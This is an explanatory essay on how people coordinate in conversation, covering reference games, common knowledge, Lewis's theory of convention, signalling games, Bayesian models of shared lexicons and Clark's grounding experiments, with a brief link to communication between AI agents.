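# Interactive alignment and common ground in human dialogue, and what they predict for agents that share beliefs

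## What two people have to coordinate when they talk

People in conversation reuse each other's words and sentence forms, settle on names for things that had none, and tend to end up with much the same picture of what they are discussing. Psychologists of language call this alignment. Partners also build up common ground, the knowledge and assumptions they believe they share and use as the basis for what they say next. Philosophers, psychologists and neuroscientists explain differently how alignment and common ground arise, and they disagree about how much of each a successful conversation needs.

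Garrod and Anderson (1987), in *Saying what you mean in dialogue*, recorded pairs of Glasgow students playing a computer game in which they had to tell each other their positions in a maze of boxes. In one game, player A first said he was in the "second box", two from the bottom. His partner, B, asked what "second box" meant, and A explained that he was counting from the left. B then gave his own position by columns. A restated it as column four, and B corrected him to column five. A next said he was in the "bottom row", meaning a horizontal line of boxes, but shortly afterwards B said he was in "row five", meaning a vertical one. A adopted B's usage without questioning it. B then dropped the word "row" and gave only a pair of numbers, "three, three". A replied in the same way, and they used coordinates for the remaining 54 descriptions.

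The players needed common words, but they also needed the same picture of the maze, because "row" is little use to a listener who sees horizontal lines when the speaker sees vertical ones. Psychologists call such a picture a situation model, which is a person's mental representation of what the talk is about. Each player also needed some reason to think that the other had the same words and picture, or he could hardly have risked saying anything as terse as "three, three".

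People can have any of these without the rest. Garrod and Anderson describe how words can match while mental pictures differ. In a five-by-five grid with letters for the columns and numbers for the rows, the centre box is "C 3" whichever corner the speaker counts from. Two players who start from opposite corners will agree about the centre, assume they are using the same scheme, and go to opposite ends of the maze when one of them says "A 1". The pictures can also match before either player knows that they do. In another of the recorded games, one player announced a six-by-six matrix and recited the letters A to F, and his partner replied, unprompted, with the numbers 1 to 6. Both later told the experimenters that they knew the board game battleships. Each presumably had the scheme in mind from the start, but neither had grounds for relying on it until the recital.

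Alignment is similarity between partners in their words, grammar or mental representations. It does not require them to agree about anything else. Garrod and Pickering (2004), in *Why is conversation so easy?*, observe that people who are arguing or lying to each other still have to understand one another, so presumably they align too. AI safety researchers use the word differently, for the goal of making AI systems safe by getting them to act as people intend. Here, "AI alignment" refers to that goal, and "alignment" alone refers to similarity between partners.

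### Common knowledge

Everyone in a group can know something without anyone knowing that the others know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes a class whose students all know that the instructor will be late, though each thinks she may be the only one who knows. Then one student tells the class that the instructor said he would be late again. The students learn nothing new about the instructor, but what they all knew is now common knowledge, which means that each student knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on without end.

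The extra levels can change what people do. In a puzzle that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts from the mathematician J. E. Littlewood, some guests at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each guest can see every face except their own. Suppose exactly two guests, Ann and Bob, are messy. The cook announces that at least one guest has sauce on their face, and that he will keep ringing a bell until all the messy guests have wiped their faces. Ann and Bob already knew that at least one guest was messy, because each could see the sauce on the other's face. But Ann did not know that Bob knew it, because for all she knew her own face was clean, in which case Bob would have seen only clean faces.

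At the first bell, neither of them moves. Ann can now reason that if her face were clean, Bob would have seen no sauce on it, concluded from the announcement that he was the messy one, and reached for a napkin. He didn't, so her face must be messy. Bob reasons the same way about Ann, and at the second bell both wipe their faces. If the cook had rung the bell without saying anything, Ann could not have concluded anything from Bob's sitting still.

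The usual definition builds the levels one at a time. At level one, everyone knows that p. At level two, everyone knows that everyone knows that p, and each further level puts another "everyone knows that" in front. A proposition is common knowledge when every level holds. (The terms vary: in the Stanford Encyclopedia "mutual knowledge" means level one alone, whereas Garrod and Anderson, like many psychologists, use it for the whole series.)

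Nobody can check an infinite list, and even its first few levels are too much to check. The entry on common ground in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of Ken and Maggy, who have agreed to meet at the British Museum at noon. The first four levels contain 30 propositions about who has what information, and with ten people the total is more than 11,000. Two other definitions avoid the list. In the reflexive definition, Ken and Maggy each believe that they expect to meet at noon, and each believe this whole statement, including the part about believing it. The philosopher David Lewis's definition starts from a basis, here their spoken agreement. Both have information that the agreement took place, and the agreement indicates to each of them that both have this information and that they expect to meet at noon. These conditions are finite, and a person could plausibly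 hold them in mind. With suitable assumptions about how people reason, anyone who needs the higher levels can derive them.

Common ground is looser than common knowledge in one respect, because it includes beliefs and assumptions, which can be false. The two players who count from opposite corners and both say "C 3" may each wrongly believe that they share a scheme, and correctly believe that the other thinks so too.

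### The three tasks behind most of the evidence

Understanding is hard to measure in everyday talk, because an observer seldom knows what the speaker meant or how the listener understood it. Experimenters therefore give pairs of people a task that lets an observer check both.

In a reference game, one player describes an item so that another can pick it out of a set. *Changing Ideas about Reference* (Clark and Bangerter) traces the method to Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer, who in the 1960s had people describe abstract drawings to a partner. One speaker first called a drawing an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand. *Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) used tangrams, which are black shapes made from seven simple pieces. Many of the shapes look vaguely like people. Two students sat on either side of an opaque screen, each with the same 12 figures on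 cards. The director's cards lay in a fixed order, in two rows of six, and the matcher's lay in a random order. The director described the cards in sequence, and the matcher rearranged hers until she thought the orders matched. Both could talk as much as they liked. The experimenters then told them of any mistakes and shuffled both sets for the next round. Eight pairs each played six rounds, which took about 25 minutes.

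Tangrams suit the purpose because they have no established names. Clark and Bangerter report that different speakers called the same figure "the rice bag", "the whale", "the complacent one" and "the stretched-out stop sign". Each pair has to find its own way of seeing the figure, and the transcript records how they do it. Researchers usually count the words and speaking turns that each figure takes. In the tangram experiment, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last. However, the director does most of the describing, and a matcher who says "okay" gives little evidence of how she sees the figure.

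In Garrod and Anderson's maze game, both players have to describe where they are. The players sat in separate rooms, each with a screen showing a maze of boxes connected by paths. Each could see their own position and goal but not their partner's. Gates blocked some of the paths, in different places for the two players. Each player's screen also marked certain boxes as switches, which the partner could not see. When the partner moved into one of these boxes, all of the player's gates changed, opening the closed paths and closing the open ones. A player stuck behind a gate therefore had to find out where their partner was and direct them to a switch. In some games, a computer-controlled monster also chased whichever player was nearer, and the game ended if it caught one.

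The experimenters recorded 56 games and logged every move so they could compare each description with the position it described. They sorted nearly all of the 1,396 descriptions into four schemes. For the same box, a player might give a path to follow (from the bottom right, two along and two up), a coordinate (C 4), a line and a place on it (third column from the right, two from the bottom), or a part of a shape (the top left-hand corner of the rectangle). Each scheme goes with a different way of picturing the maze, so the classification gives evidence about the players' situation models as well as their vocabulary. The inference is indirect, since nobody can see a situation model, and the "C 3" case is a reason to be cautious about it. Partners' schemes matched much more closely than those of players from different pairs. Garrod and Anderson also formed three new pairs from people who had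 played a month earlier and had mostly used different schemes.

In both games a pair can use any name or scheme as long as both partners use the same one, but in a joint perceptual decision they can agree and still be wrong. In *Optimally interacting minds* (2010), Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues showed two people a pair of displays in succession, each for 85 milliseconds. Each display was a ring of six striped patches, and in one display a single patch had slightly higher contrast than the rest. Each person privately chose the display they thought contained the odd patch. The two then compared choices and, if they differed, talked until they settled on a joint answer. In most versions of the experiment, the experimenters then told them which answer was right.

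Bahrami and colleagues varied the contrast to measure how sensitive each person was, how sensitive the pair was when deciding together, and whether the pair did better than its better member. In one of their four experiments, they secretly added visual noise to one partner's display on some trials, so that the two differed in reliability without being told. In another, partners could communicate only their choices, and in a third, the researchers withheld the correct answers. Partners of similar sensitivity gained from talking, but badly matched partners could do worse together than the better partner alone.

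### How far to trust a partner's report

A person in the perceptual task has some evidence of her own and hears a report from somebody who has seen the same displays. How much should the report move her? Bayes' rule answers this most simply in terms of odds. The odds on a hypothesis H are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. When new evidence E comes in,

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio,

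or in full

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = (P(H) / P(not-H)) × (P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)).

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false.

Suppose a woman's own glimpse leaves her 60 per cent confident that the odd patch was in the first display. Her odds on the second display are 40 to 60, or 2/3. Her partner, who is right 80 per cent of the time whichever display holds the patch, says "second". He is four times as likely to say "second" when that is right (0.8) as when it is wrong (0.2), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her new odds on the second display are 2/3 × 4 = 8/3, a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent, so she should change her answer to "second".

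The multiplication is valid only if the partner's report is independent evidence, meaning that, given the true answer, his chance of saying "second" does not depend on what she saw or said. If a third person just repeats what the partner told him and she multiplies by 4 again, her odds rise to 32/3 and her confidence to about 91 per cent, even though no one has made a new observation.

The same rule applies to guesses about what a partner means. A player who hears the centre box called "C 3" learns nothing about which corner his partner counts from, because the name is equally likely under all four schemes. Every likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. A corner box has a different name under each scheme, so hearing his partner name one would tell him which scheme the partner uses.

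### Four accounts

Designers of multi-agent AI systems look to this research because their agents, like people, must interpret the messages they receive from each other and decide how much to trust them. Sometimes the agents also send explicit probabilities, which need the same judgment. Studies of human pairs provide measured cases of partners coordinating well or badly when they cannot inspect each other's minds.

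Four theories offer accounts of how people coordinate when they talk. Lewis explained shared language by convention, a regularity that members of a community follow because each expects the others to, even though a different regularity would have worked. Herbert Clark and his colleagues hold that partners work together to establish that they have understood each thing said well enough for their current purpose. They call this process grounding, and hold that common ground grows through it. Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod's theory of interactive alignment is that partners come to share representations largely through automatic priming, in which recently hearing or producing a word or structure makes a person more likely to use it. In active inference, agents perceive and act so as to minimise free energy, a bound on how surprising their observations are under their own probabilistic model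 of the world. Proponents of this theory treat communication as inference by agents who share such a model.

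## Lewis's account of convention

Nearly all philosophers agree that words get their meanings by convention, in the sense that any other sound could mean "cow" as long as other speakers used it too. They disagree about what a convention is. It can't always be an agreement, because the first speakers would have needed a language in which to agree. Bertrand Russell remarked in 1921 that we can hardly imagine a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" settling what to call a cow. In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis explained how a group could have a convention that no one had ever proposed.

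Lewis started from coordination problems, in which people do well only if their choices fit together, and more than one combination would fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of two people who want to meet for dinner at one of two restaurants, Luigi's or Fabio's, and don't care which. If both go to Luigi's, neither could do better by changing plans alone, so the pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium. The same is true if both go to Fabio's. Each should go wherever the other is going, but the other faces the same choice, so neither can work out where to go from the payoffs alone.

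People often coordinate anyway. The economist Thomas Schelling asked people when and where they would meet a friend in New York City on a given day if the two couldn't talk beforehand, and most chose noon at Grand Central Station. An option that stands out like this is salient. Lewis argued that people first reach a solution by chance, by agreement or because it is salient, and that precedent then makes it more salient. If the two diners met at Luigi's last week, Luigi's is the obvious choice this week. Eventually everyone expects everyone else to follow the precedent, which gives each person a reason to follow it too.

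His definition concerns a regularity R in how the members of a population behave in a recurring situation. R is a convention if and only if five things are true in every instance of the situation, and it is common knowledge in the population that they are:

1. All the members follow R.
2. Each member expects the others to follow it.
3. The members have much the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions.
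4. As long as no more than one person departs from R, each member wants all of them to follow it.
5. There is another regularity, R′, which nobody could follow at the same time as R. If no more than one person departed from R′, each member would want all of them to follow that instead.

Driving on the right satisfies all five clauses. Taken literally, clause 1 rules out even one driver on the wrong side, but Lewis eventually allowed some exceptions. Clause 4 requires more than a Nash equilibrium, because each driver who keeps right must also want the others to keep right. The economist Robert Sugden objects that some conventions don't meet this requirement. For example, when the convention is that people keep what they already hold, each holder would still be glad if others gave up what they hold. Clause 4 fits language better, at least where speakers want to be understood. Clause 5 requires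 conventions to be arbitrary. Eating is not a convention, even though everyone does it, because no alternative would serve the same purpose.

### A signalling game

Lewis applied the definition to simple signals. In his example, a sexton can see whether British troops are staying home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs lanterns in a belfry to tell Paul Revere what to do. If we ignore the case where the troops stay home, there are two states (land and sea), two signals (one lantern and two) and two acts (warning people of an attack by land or by sea). Suppose the states are equally likely, and both men get 1 if the warning is right and 0 if it is wrong.

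The sexton's strategy specifies what to hang in each state, and Revere's specifies what to do on seeing each signal, so each man has four possible strategies. The table shows their average payoff for every combination, with the sexton's strategies in the rows and Revere's in the columns.

| | One lantern: warn of land; two: sea | One lantern: warn of sea; two: land | Always warn of land | Always warn of sea |
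|---|---|---|---|---|
| One lantern for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two lanterns for land, one for sea | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one lantern | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two lanterns | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only two of the 16 combinations always produce the right warning. Lewis called these signalling systems. Swapping the two signals turns either system into the other without changing any payoff, so neither is better. If the men use one lantern for land, it is because they, or people before them, happened to start that way.

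The table also contains four equilibria in which the lanterns carry no information. If the sexton always hangs one lantern, Revere gains nothing by watching the belfry, and if Revere always gives the same warning, the sexton gains nothing by varying the signal. But neither man has a reason to keep doing what he does, because he would lose nothing by trying something else.

### How much the participants must know

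Lewis's common-knowledge condition has drawn much of the criticism. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe, as a matter of religion, that theirs is the only possible language. The fifth clause is then not common knowledge among them, yet their words are surely as conventional as anyone's. For Burge, their language is arbitrary because it arose by historical accident and they could, with similar effort, have learned another that served as well, whether or not they know this. Infants pose a similar problem. Moore (2012), in *Imitation and conventional communication*, points out that they have to take part in conventions to learn their first words. He argues that they could do so by imitation, because accounts like Lewis's overstate what a convention requires.

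Lewis revised his analysis in a 1975 paper, "Languages and Language", though mainly for a different reason. A listener usually responds to an ordinary statement by believing it, and believing is not an action, so the 1969 definition did not cover it. In the new version, expecting others to conform must give each person a good reason to conform too, and this can be a reason to believe as well as a reason to act. On this view, a community uses a language if it has a convention of being truthful and trusting in that language. Speakers try to say only what is true in it, and listeners believe what they hear. Some critics reply that a person who expects to be believed has a reason to lie if he wants others to hold false beliefs.

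Lewis's revised account still requires shared knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six conditions for it, the last of which is that the other five are common knowledge. Lewis allowed this knowledge to be merely potential, available to anyone who thought hard enough. Nobody therefore has to work through the endless levels of knowing what others know, a difficulty that Clark's account of common ground also has to deal with. This helps less with Burge's believers, who might think very hard and remain convinced that no other language is possible.

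### Conventions without common knowledge

Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who works on evolutionary game theory, showed that signalling systems can arise among agents who have no expectations about each other. In one of his models, the replicator dynamics, a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below.

Suppose a large population plays the lantern game, and 55 per cent of receivers take one lantern to mean land and two to mean sea, while the rest read the signals the other way round. Senders start evenly divided between the two matching codes. Those who hang one lantern for land succeed 55 per cent of the time, against 45 per cent for the others, so their share grows. Receivers who read one lantern as land then do better too, and soon nearly everyone uses the same code. If 55 per cent of receivers had started with the opposite reading,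 the other code would have spread instead. Skyrms wrote in 1996 that "which signaling system is selected is a matter of chance, not of salience".

The model makes most sense for animals that inherit their behaviour, and critics ask why it should describe people, who act on beliefs. One answer is that trial and error by individuals, which Skyrms studied in *Signals* (2010), can have much the same effect. Suppose the sexton gives both signals a weight of 1 for nights when the troops come by land, and chooses between them in proportion to their weights. If he hangs one lantern and Revere happens to give the right warning, he adds 1 to that signal's weight, and on the next such night he hangs one lantern with probability 2/3. Revere adjusts his responses in the same way. Lucky guesses become more likely to recur, and neither man needs any view about what the other is thinking.

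This kind of learning can get stuck on an imperfect code. Suppose again that the troops sometimes stay home, and that staying home, attacking by land and attacking by sea are equally likely. The sexton hangs either no lantern or one when the troops stay home, and two for an attack by land or sea. Revere goes home when he sees none or one, and guesses between land and sea when he sees two. He is right every time the troops stay home and half the time when they attack, which is 2/3 of the time overall. A code that is right every time is available, but neither man can reach it by changing alone. If the sexton began to hang one lantern for an attack by land, Revere would go home. If Revere began to treat one lantern as a sign of an attack by land, he would raise a false alarm, because the sexton hangs one only when the troops stay home. They would have to change together, and a pair that only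 repeats what has worked may never do so.

Sugden doubts that such models can do without salience. Any learner has to decide which pattern past behaviour shows. A partner who has played the same move 20 times may be about to play it again or may be following a rule to switch after 20, and the record fits both equally well. Two people will learn to coordinate only if they find the same patterns natural to continue, and Sugden argues that the learning models take this for granted. If he is right, an account of convention can drop common knowledge but still needs people to share some sense of what counts as "the same again".

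Experimental results are compatible with both sides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work by Justin Bruner, Cailin O'Connor and colleagues (2018), who found that people playing signalling games in small groups behaved much as the replicator dynamics predicts.

### From pairs to communities

Two people can work out a name for something (a conceptual pact) without it becoming a convention in their community. Garrod and Doherty (1994), in *Conversation, co-ordination and convention*, used the maze game to study how pacts become conventions. Some players kept the same partner throughout, while others belonged to a small community and changed partners from game to game. The community converged on a single way of describing the maze, and its members' descriptions eventually matched more closely than those of the isolated partners.

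One reason, which Lewis's theory suggests, is that old partners can keep using several schemes because each has seen the other use them, whereas someone facing a new partner is safest with whatever most of the group uses. Garrod and Doherty also discuss a simpler mechanism that Garrod and Anderson had proposed, in which speakers describe things the way they last had to understand them. A player who does this carries one partner's scheme to the next without forming any expectation about the group.

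Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, built a model in which people do form such expectations. Each agent is unsure of its partner's lexicon, meaning which words the partner uses for which objects. It is also unsure how lexicons vary across the community. Write φₖ for the lexicon of partner k, Θ for the pattern in the community, and Dₖ for what has happened so far with partner k. After each exchange the agent applies Bayes' rule:

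P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The first term on the right measures how well a lexicon explains what this partner has said and done. The second measures how likely the lexicon is, given how people in the community generally talk, and the third is the agent's prior belief about the community. The agent uses the result to talk to partner k, and its updated belief about Θ to talk to a stranger.

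The simplest simulation has two objects and two words, like the lantern game. Say the objects are a circle and a square. The listener begins with a probability of 1/4 on each of the four possible lexicons. The speaker says the first word, and the listener picks the circle, which turns out to be right. A sensible speaker would almost certainly have chosen that word if it meant "circle" and the other meant "square", almost never if the meanings were reversed, and half the time if both words meant the same thing. Multiplying and rescaling gives probabilities of about 1/2 for the first lexicon, 0 for the reversed one, and 1/4 for each of the other two. The listener is now 75 per cent sure that the first word means "circle", and equally sure that the second word, which nobody has used yet, means "square".

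After a wrong guess, the two agents learn from different evidence. The listener learns what the speaker meant, while the speaker learns how the listener interpreted it, and they have to resolve the conflict in later exchanges. In 1,000 simulated games, Hawkins and colleagues found that accuracy rose over time and that different pairs settled on different codes, although all the agents had started with the same beliefs. The agents reason about how a partner would use or interpret a word, but not about further levels of common knowledge. The model reproduced the human results without this deeper reasoning.

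The model also explains why descriptions get shorter, as they did in the tangram experiment. Suppose a speaker has two words for an object and is 55 per cent sure of each. If she uses one, there is a 45 per cent chance that it will point her partner to the wrong object. If she uses both, the chance that both mislead falls to about 20 per cent (0.45 × 0.45). About half the time the words conflict and her partner learns nothing, which does less harm than a false belief. So she starts with the longer description and drops the extra word once her partner's choices have made her confident.

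If she kept a single lexicon for everybody (complete pooling), she would keep using her short names with a stranger. She would have to start from scratch with each new partner if she kept a separate lexicon for each and learned nothing general (no pooling). The model that Hawkins and colleagues propose lies in between. However long she plays with one partner, she has sampled only one member of the community. In a simplified version, she starts out thinking that two meanings of a word are equally likely. Once she is sure that one partner uses it in the first sense, her probability that a stranger will do the same is 2/3. It rises to 3/4 after two such partners and 4/5 after three.

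To test this, the researchers put 92 people into 23 groups of four and had them describe tangrams to each other by text chat. Everyone played 16 trials with each of the other three members, and coloured avatars showed when the partner changed. Speakers shortened their descriptions with each partner and lengthened them again when they met a new one, but their opening descriptions grew shorter from one partner to the next. Only the in-between model predicted all three effects. Group members who were not paired at the time also became more likely to use the same words as each other.

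Practice could explain some of this, since people may get better at describing tangrams. Hawkins and colleagues reply that descriptions converged within groups but differed between them, which practice alone would not produce. They used a lenient criterion, counting two descriptions as matching if they shared a single content word, but they report similar results with stricter measures.

In another experiment, they asked whether circumstances favour some conventions over others. Pairs used invented words such as "niwa" to pick out shapes on a screen. For some pairs, every display included a shape that differed from the target only in a fine detail, such as its shade, while for others no display did. The analysis included 127 pairs from the 278 people recruited. Pairs who needed the fine distinctions developed more words for individual shapes than the other pairs, who used more general words.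 The sound "niwa" was arbitrary, as Lewis would expect, but whether it came to name one shape or several depended partly on what the pair needed to tell apart.

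## Clark's account of common ground and grounding

Two people who share the conventions of English may still fail to understand each other. One may not hear the word "car", or may not know which car the other has in mind. Herbert Clark, a psychologist at Stanford University, and his colleagues have studied how people notice and fix these problems as they talk. They treat conversation as a joint action, in which neither person can do their part alone.

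Clark and Bangerter compare conversation to a piano duet. June plays the right-hand part of a Bach invention while David plays the left. A recording might sound just like one by a single pianist, but June can't intend her part as half of a duet unless she believes that David is trying to play the other half. When the two talk, they have to coordinate at four levels. David has to attend to the sounds and gestures June makes, identify the words she presents, understand what she means by them, and consider anything she proposes, such as that he answer a question. Success at one level is evidence of success at the levels below it. If David gives a sensible answer, June can infer that he understood the question and therefore heard it.

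### Presenting and accepting

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, discuss a recorded conversation in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling over the last word. Barbara says "have a car?", Alan says "yeah", and Barbara says "no". Clark and Brennan argue that Alan only presented his question when he uttered the sentence, and didn't manage to ask it until Barbara understood him. On the usual view, uttering the sentence was enough.

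They divide a contribution to a conversation into two phases. In the presentation phase, A produces an utterance for B to consider. He assumes that if she gives strong enough evidence, he can believe that she has understood. In the acceptance phase, B gives evidence that she believes she understands. She assumes that once A registers this evidence, he will also believe that she understands. The acceptance phase can contain smaller contributions. For example, Barbara's query was a presentation, which Alan accepted by saying "yeah".

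The strength of the evidence needed to show understanding depends on the purpose of the conversation. Under the grounding criterion, both people must come to believe that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". A listener needs only the gist of a friend's holiday story but every digit of a telephone number. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 per cent of the time. Partners may also set different criteria. A father teaching his five-year-old to work a machine may keep checking long after the child thinks he has understood.

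Clark and Brennan argue that speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, rather than assuming so from silence. The most basic evidence is continued attention. A listener who keeps looking at the speaker is probably following, whereas one who looks puzzled or turns to someone else probably isn't. A listener can also nod or say "uh huh", which passes up a chance to ask for clarification and so implies that she doesn't need any. A relevant reply is more revealing, because it shows how she interpreted what she heard. In a Marx Brothers routine, Miss Dimple asks Chico where she can get hold of him, and he warns her that he is ticklish. His answer shows her that he took "get hold of" literally, so she asks where he lives. Listeners can also show their understanding explicitly, by repeating the speaker's words, describing the same thing in another way or pointing at it.

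This requirement seems to lead to an endless exchange, because "uh huh" would itself need positive evidence, and so would whatever the speaker says to acknowledge it. Clark and Brennan reply that some evidence needs no acceptance of its own. Continued attention needs none because it isn't an utterance, and a relevant reply starts the next contribution while it completes the last one. In one of their examples, A reads out part of a book's catalogue number, B repeats it, A says "yes", and B thanks him, which accepts the "yes" and moves the conversation on.

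### Sharing the work

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs proposed a principle of least collaborative effort: speaker and listener try to minimise the work they do between them, from the start of a contribution until both accept it. This replaced the view in earlier theories that a speaker should find the shortest expression that will let the listener identify what she means.

A conversation that Clark and Bangerter take from the sociologists Harvey Sacks and Emanuel Schegloff shows the difference. Ann wants to mention a couple called Ford, but isn't sure that Betty knows them by name. She says "the Fords?" with a rising intonation and pauses. Betty doesn't respond, so Ann tries "Mrs Holmes Ford?" and then "the cellist?", at which Betty says "oh yes". Ann's first attempt would count as a failure if speakers had to find an adequate expression on their own, but it was a reasonable thing to try. Suppose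 the name takes one second to say, a full description takes five, and Betty has an even chance of recognising the name. Trying the name first takes one second if she recognises it and six if she doesn't, an average of 3.5 seconds, while always giving the description takes five.

The same principle explains why speakers often start a sentence before they have planned it and correct it as they go. A long silence would take up both the speaker's and the listener's time, and the listener can help with the repair.

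### The regress of mutual knowledge

Each completed contribution adds to the partners' common ground, which they use to interpret the next one. In a 1981 paper on definite reference, Clark and C. R. Marshall asked what two people must know about each other's knowledge before one can say "the cup of coffee" and expect the other to know which cup the speaker means.

Suppose June has left a cup of coffee in the kitchen for David, who notices it as he walks past. Both know about the cup, but if June doesn't know that he has seen it, she has no reason to think he will understand which cup she means by "the cup of coffee". Now suppose she saw him in a mirror as he noticed it, and he didn't realise she was watching. She expects him to understand the phrase, but David thinks she believes he hasn't seen the cup, so he may look for a different one. However many levels of knowledge the two have, a doubt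 about the next level could still cause a misunderstanding.

Clark and Marshall's solution relies on co-presence. If the cup is on the table between June and David, and she points at it, each can see the cup and can see that the other sees it. This gives them the kind of basis that Lewis described. As long as each assumes that the other is paying attention and can reason about the situation too, they can take the cup as common ground without going through the levels. Clark and Bangerter complain that too many critics have attacked common ground as if it required the whole infinite series. That was the philosopher Stephen Schiffer's definition, which Clark and Marshall rejected. June can still be mistaken in assuming that David has noticed the cup, for example if he is daydreaming.

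People who have never met can share a basis for common ground. Two strangers at a party who discover they both teach at the University of Illinois can refer to "the psychology department" and expect to be understood. Clark calls this communal common ground, because it comes from belonging to the same communities. Personal common ground is what two people have seen or discussed together.

In a 1983 experiment that Clark and Bangerter describe, a student showed people on the Stanford campus a photograph of Ronald Reagan, then president, standing beside his budget director, David Stockman. When the student asked "You know who this man is, don't you?", 80 per cent answered "Reagan", and the others asked which man he meant. When he asked "Do you have any idea at all who this man is?", nobody answered "Reagan", 20 per cent answered "Stockman", and the rest asked for clarification. The photograph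 and the words "this man" were the same each time, so people must have used what the question implied about how well known the man was. With the second question, though, most people didn't consider that enough to settle whom he meant.

### How descriptions get shorter

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs tested their account with eight pairs playing their tangram game. Over the six rounds, directors' descriptions shrank and their speaking turns per figure fell from 3.7 to about one. One director began by comparing a figure to "a person who's ice skating" with two arms sticking out in front. In the second round, he asked about "the person ice skating that has two arms", and by the fourth he called it "the ice skater". The pairs' error rate was only 2 per cent.

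The transcripts show that the early rounds took extra turns because few placements followed the simplest pattern, in which the director names a figure and the matcher says "okay". In the first round 18 per cent did, compared with 84 per cent in the sixth. Matchers asked the director to say more about 36 per cent of the figures at first, and about 3 per cent at the end. They also sometimes proposed their own descriptions. When one director described a person carrying something that looked like an upside-down hat, his partner asked if he meant "the guy that's pointing to the left". The director accepted this description and used it in the next round.

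Directors used fewer words as each round went on, as well as from one round to the next. In the first round, each figure took about 4.6 fewer words than the one before. Some of this could be because the matcher had fewer cards left to choose from. But in the last round the drop was only 0.4 words per figure, although the cards ran out just as fast. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs conclude that pairs were by then relying on names they had already agreed on. That is plausible, but descriptions by then averaged eight words, so they also had much less room to shrink.

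A 1966 experiment by Krauss and Weinheimer gives better evidence that shortening depends on the partner. According to Clark and Bangerter, speakers whose partners could respond cut their descriptions from about ten words per figure to two. Speakers who described the same figures to a tape recorder, for a future listener, didn't shorten their descriptions, so practice alone can't account for the change.

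Eight pairs is a small sample. Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the tangram game online and analysed 83 pairs who communicated by text chat. The program highlighted one figure at a time for the director, and the matcher clicked on the figure she thought he meant. The program then showed the director which figure the matcher had chosen, and showed the matcher the right answer. Each of the 12 figures came up six times.

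Directors again used fewer words each time. Between the first and last rounds, the number of pronouns fell by 94 per cent and articles and similar words by 93 per cent, but nouns by only 59 per cent. This was partly because whole phrases disappeared together, as when one director's "person raising their arms up like a choir singer" became "choir singer". Hawkins and colleagues linked each word to the word it depended on grammatically, and counted how many links separated the words that a director dropped. The average was 2.77, a small but consistent difference from the 2.90 to 2.99 expected if directors had dropped the same number of words at random.

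The words that pairs kept tended to be distinctive. Hawkins and colleagues looked for the word in each first description that the director had used for the fewest other figures. It reappeared in the final description between 24 and 31 per cent of the time, compared with at most 6.6 per cent for a word picked at random. Different pairs started with similar descriptions but diverged, so that some called a figure a "ghost" and others called the same figure an "angel". Lewis's theory predicts this arbitrariness, although a pair's choice of name was not pure chance, because pairs were more likely to keep distinctive words.

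As Clark would expect, directors shortened a description more after the matcher had chosen correctly than after a mistake. The effect was specific to that figure, so directors were not just reacting to having made an error. Matchers also said less over time, with 75 per cent sending at least one message in the first round and 4 per cent in the last. But the program showed directors whether their partners had understood. In the first round, matchers made mistakes on 23 per cent of trials when they said nothing and on 20 per cent when they wrote something, although they probably wrote more when the figure was hard. The study therefore supports the claim that people shorten descriptions when they have evidence of understanding, but gives less support to the claim that the evidence has to come from conversation.

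### Seeing the partner's work

Directors in the tangram games couldn't watch their partners choose. Clark and Krych (2004), in *Speaking while monitoring addressees for understanding*, studied what happens when directors can see their partners work. A director had a model of six to eight Lego blocks and told a builder how to copy it. Twenty-eight pairs of Stanford students each built ten models. Half of the directors could see the builder's hands and blocks, and a low barrier blocked the other half's view. Another ten directors recorded their instructions on tape, and ten builders worked from the recordings later, rewinding as often as they liked.

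Pairs took an average of 90 seconds and 213 words per model when the director could see the builder's workspace, and 194 seconds and 450 words when he couldn't. (Clark and Krych give 183 seconds for the hidden workspace in a later comparison.) Seeing each other's faces made no measurable difference. Pairs who could talk made few errors whether or not the director could see the blocks, with 12 faulty models out of 280. Without a view of the workspace, they had to check more in words. On one model that the researchers analysed in detail, checking took 21 per cent of the time when the workspace was hidden and 5 per cent when it was visible.

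The builders who worked from tape did much worse, even though they took longer.

| | Models with an error | Blocks with an error | Average time to build a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking, workspace hidden | 5% | 0.8% | 183 seconds |
| Working from a recording | 39% | 12.5% | 245 seconds |

The instructions seem to have been at fault. The original builder got all ten models wrong with the worst set, and when Clark and Krych gave that set to a second builder, he got nine wrong. But the directors who made recordings couldn't hear their builders or answer questions, and nobody showed them their mistakes between models. The experiment can't separate the effects of these limitations. Clark and Krych also note that novelists and reporters are understood without immediate feedback, apparently because they have learned to write and revise for absent readers.

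The videotapes show directors changing their instructions mid-sentence in response to what they saw. Builders often held a block just above where they thought it should go, in effect asking "here?" One director, Jane, was saying "put it on the right hand half of the" when her partner, Ken, held his block over the correct spot. About 0.3 seconds later she broke off to say "yes", then finished her sentence with "of the green rectangle". In the 16 video clips that Clark and Krych studied most closely, builders made 332 such gestures and other actions, and directors interrupted themselves at least 44 times to deal with them.

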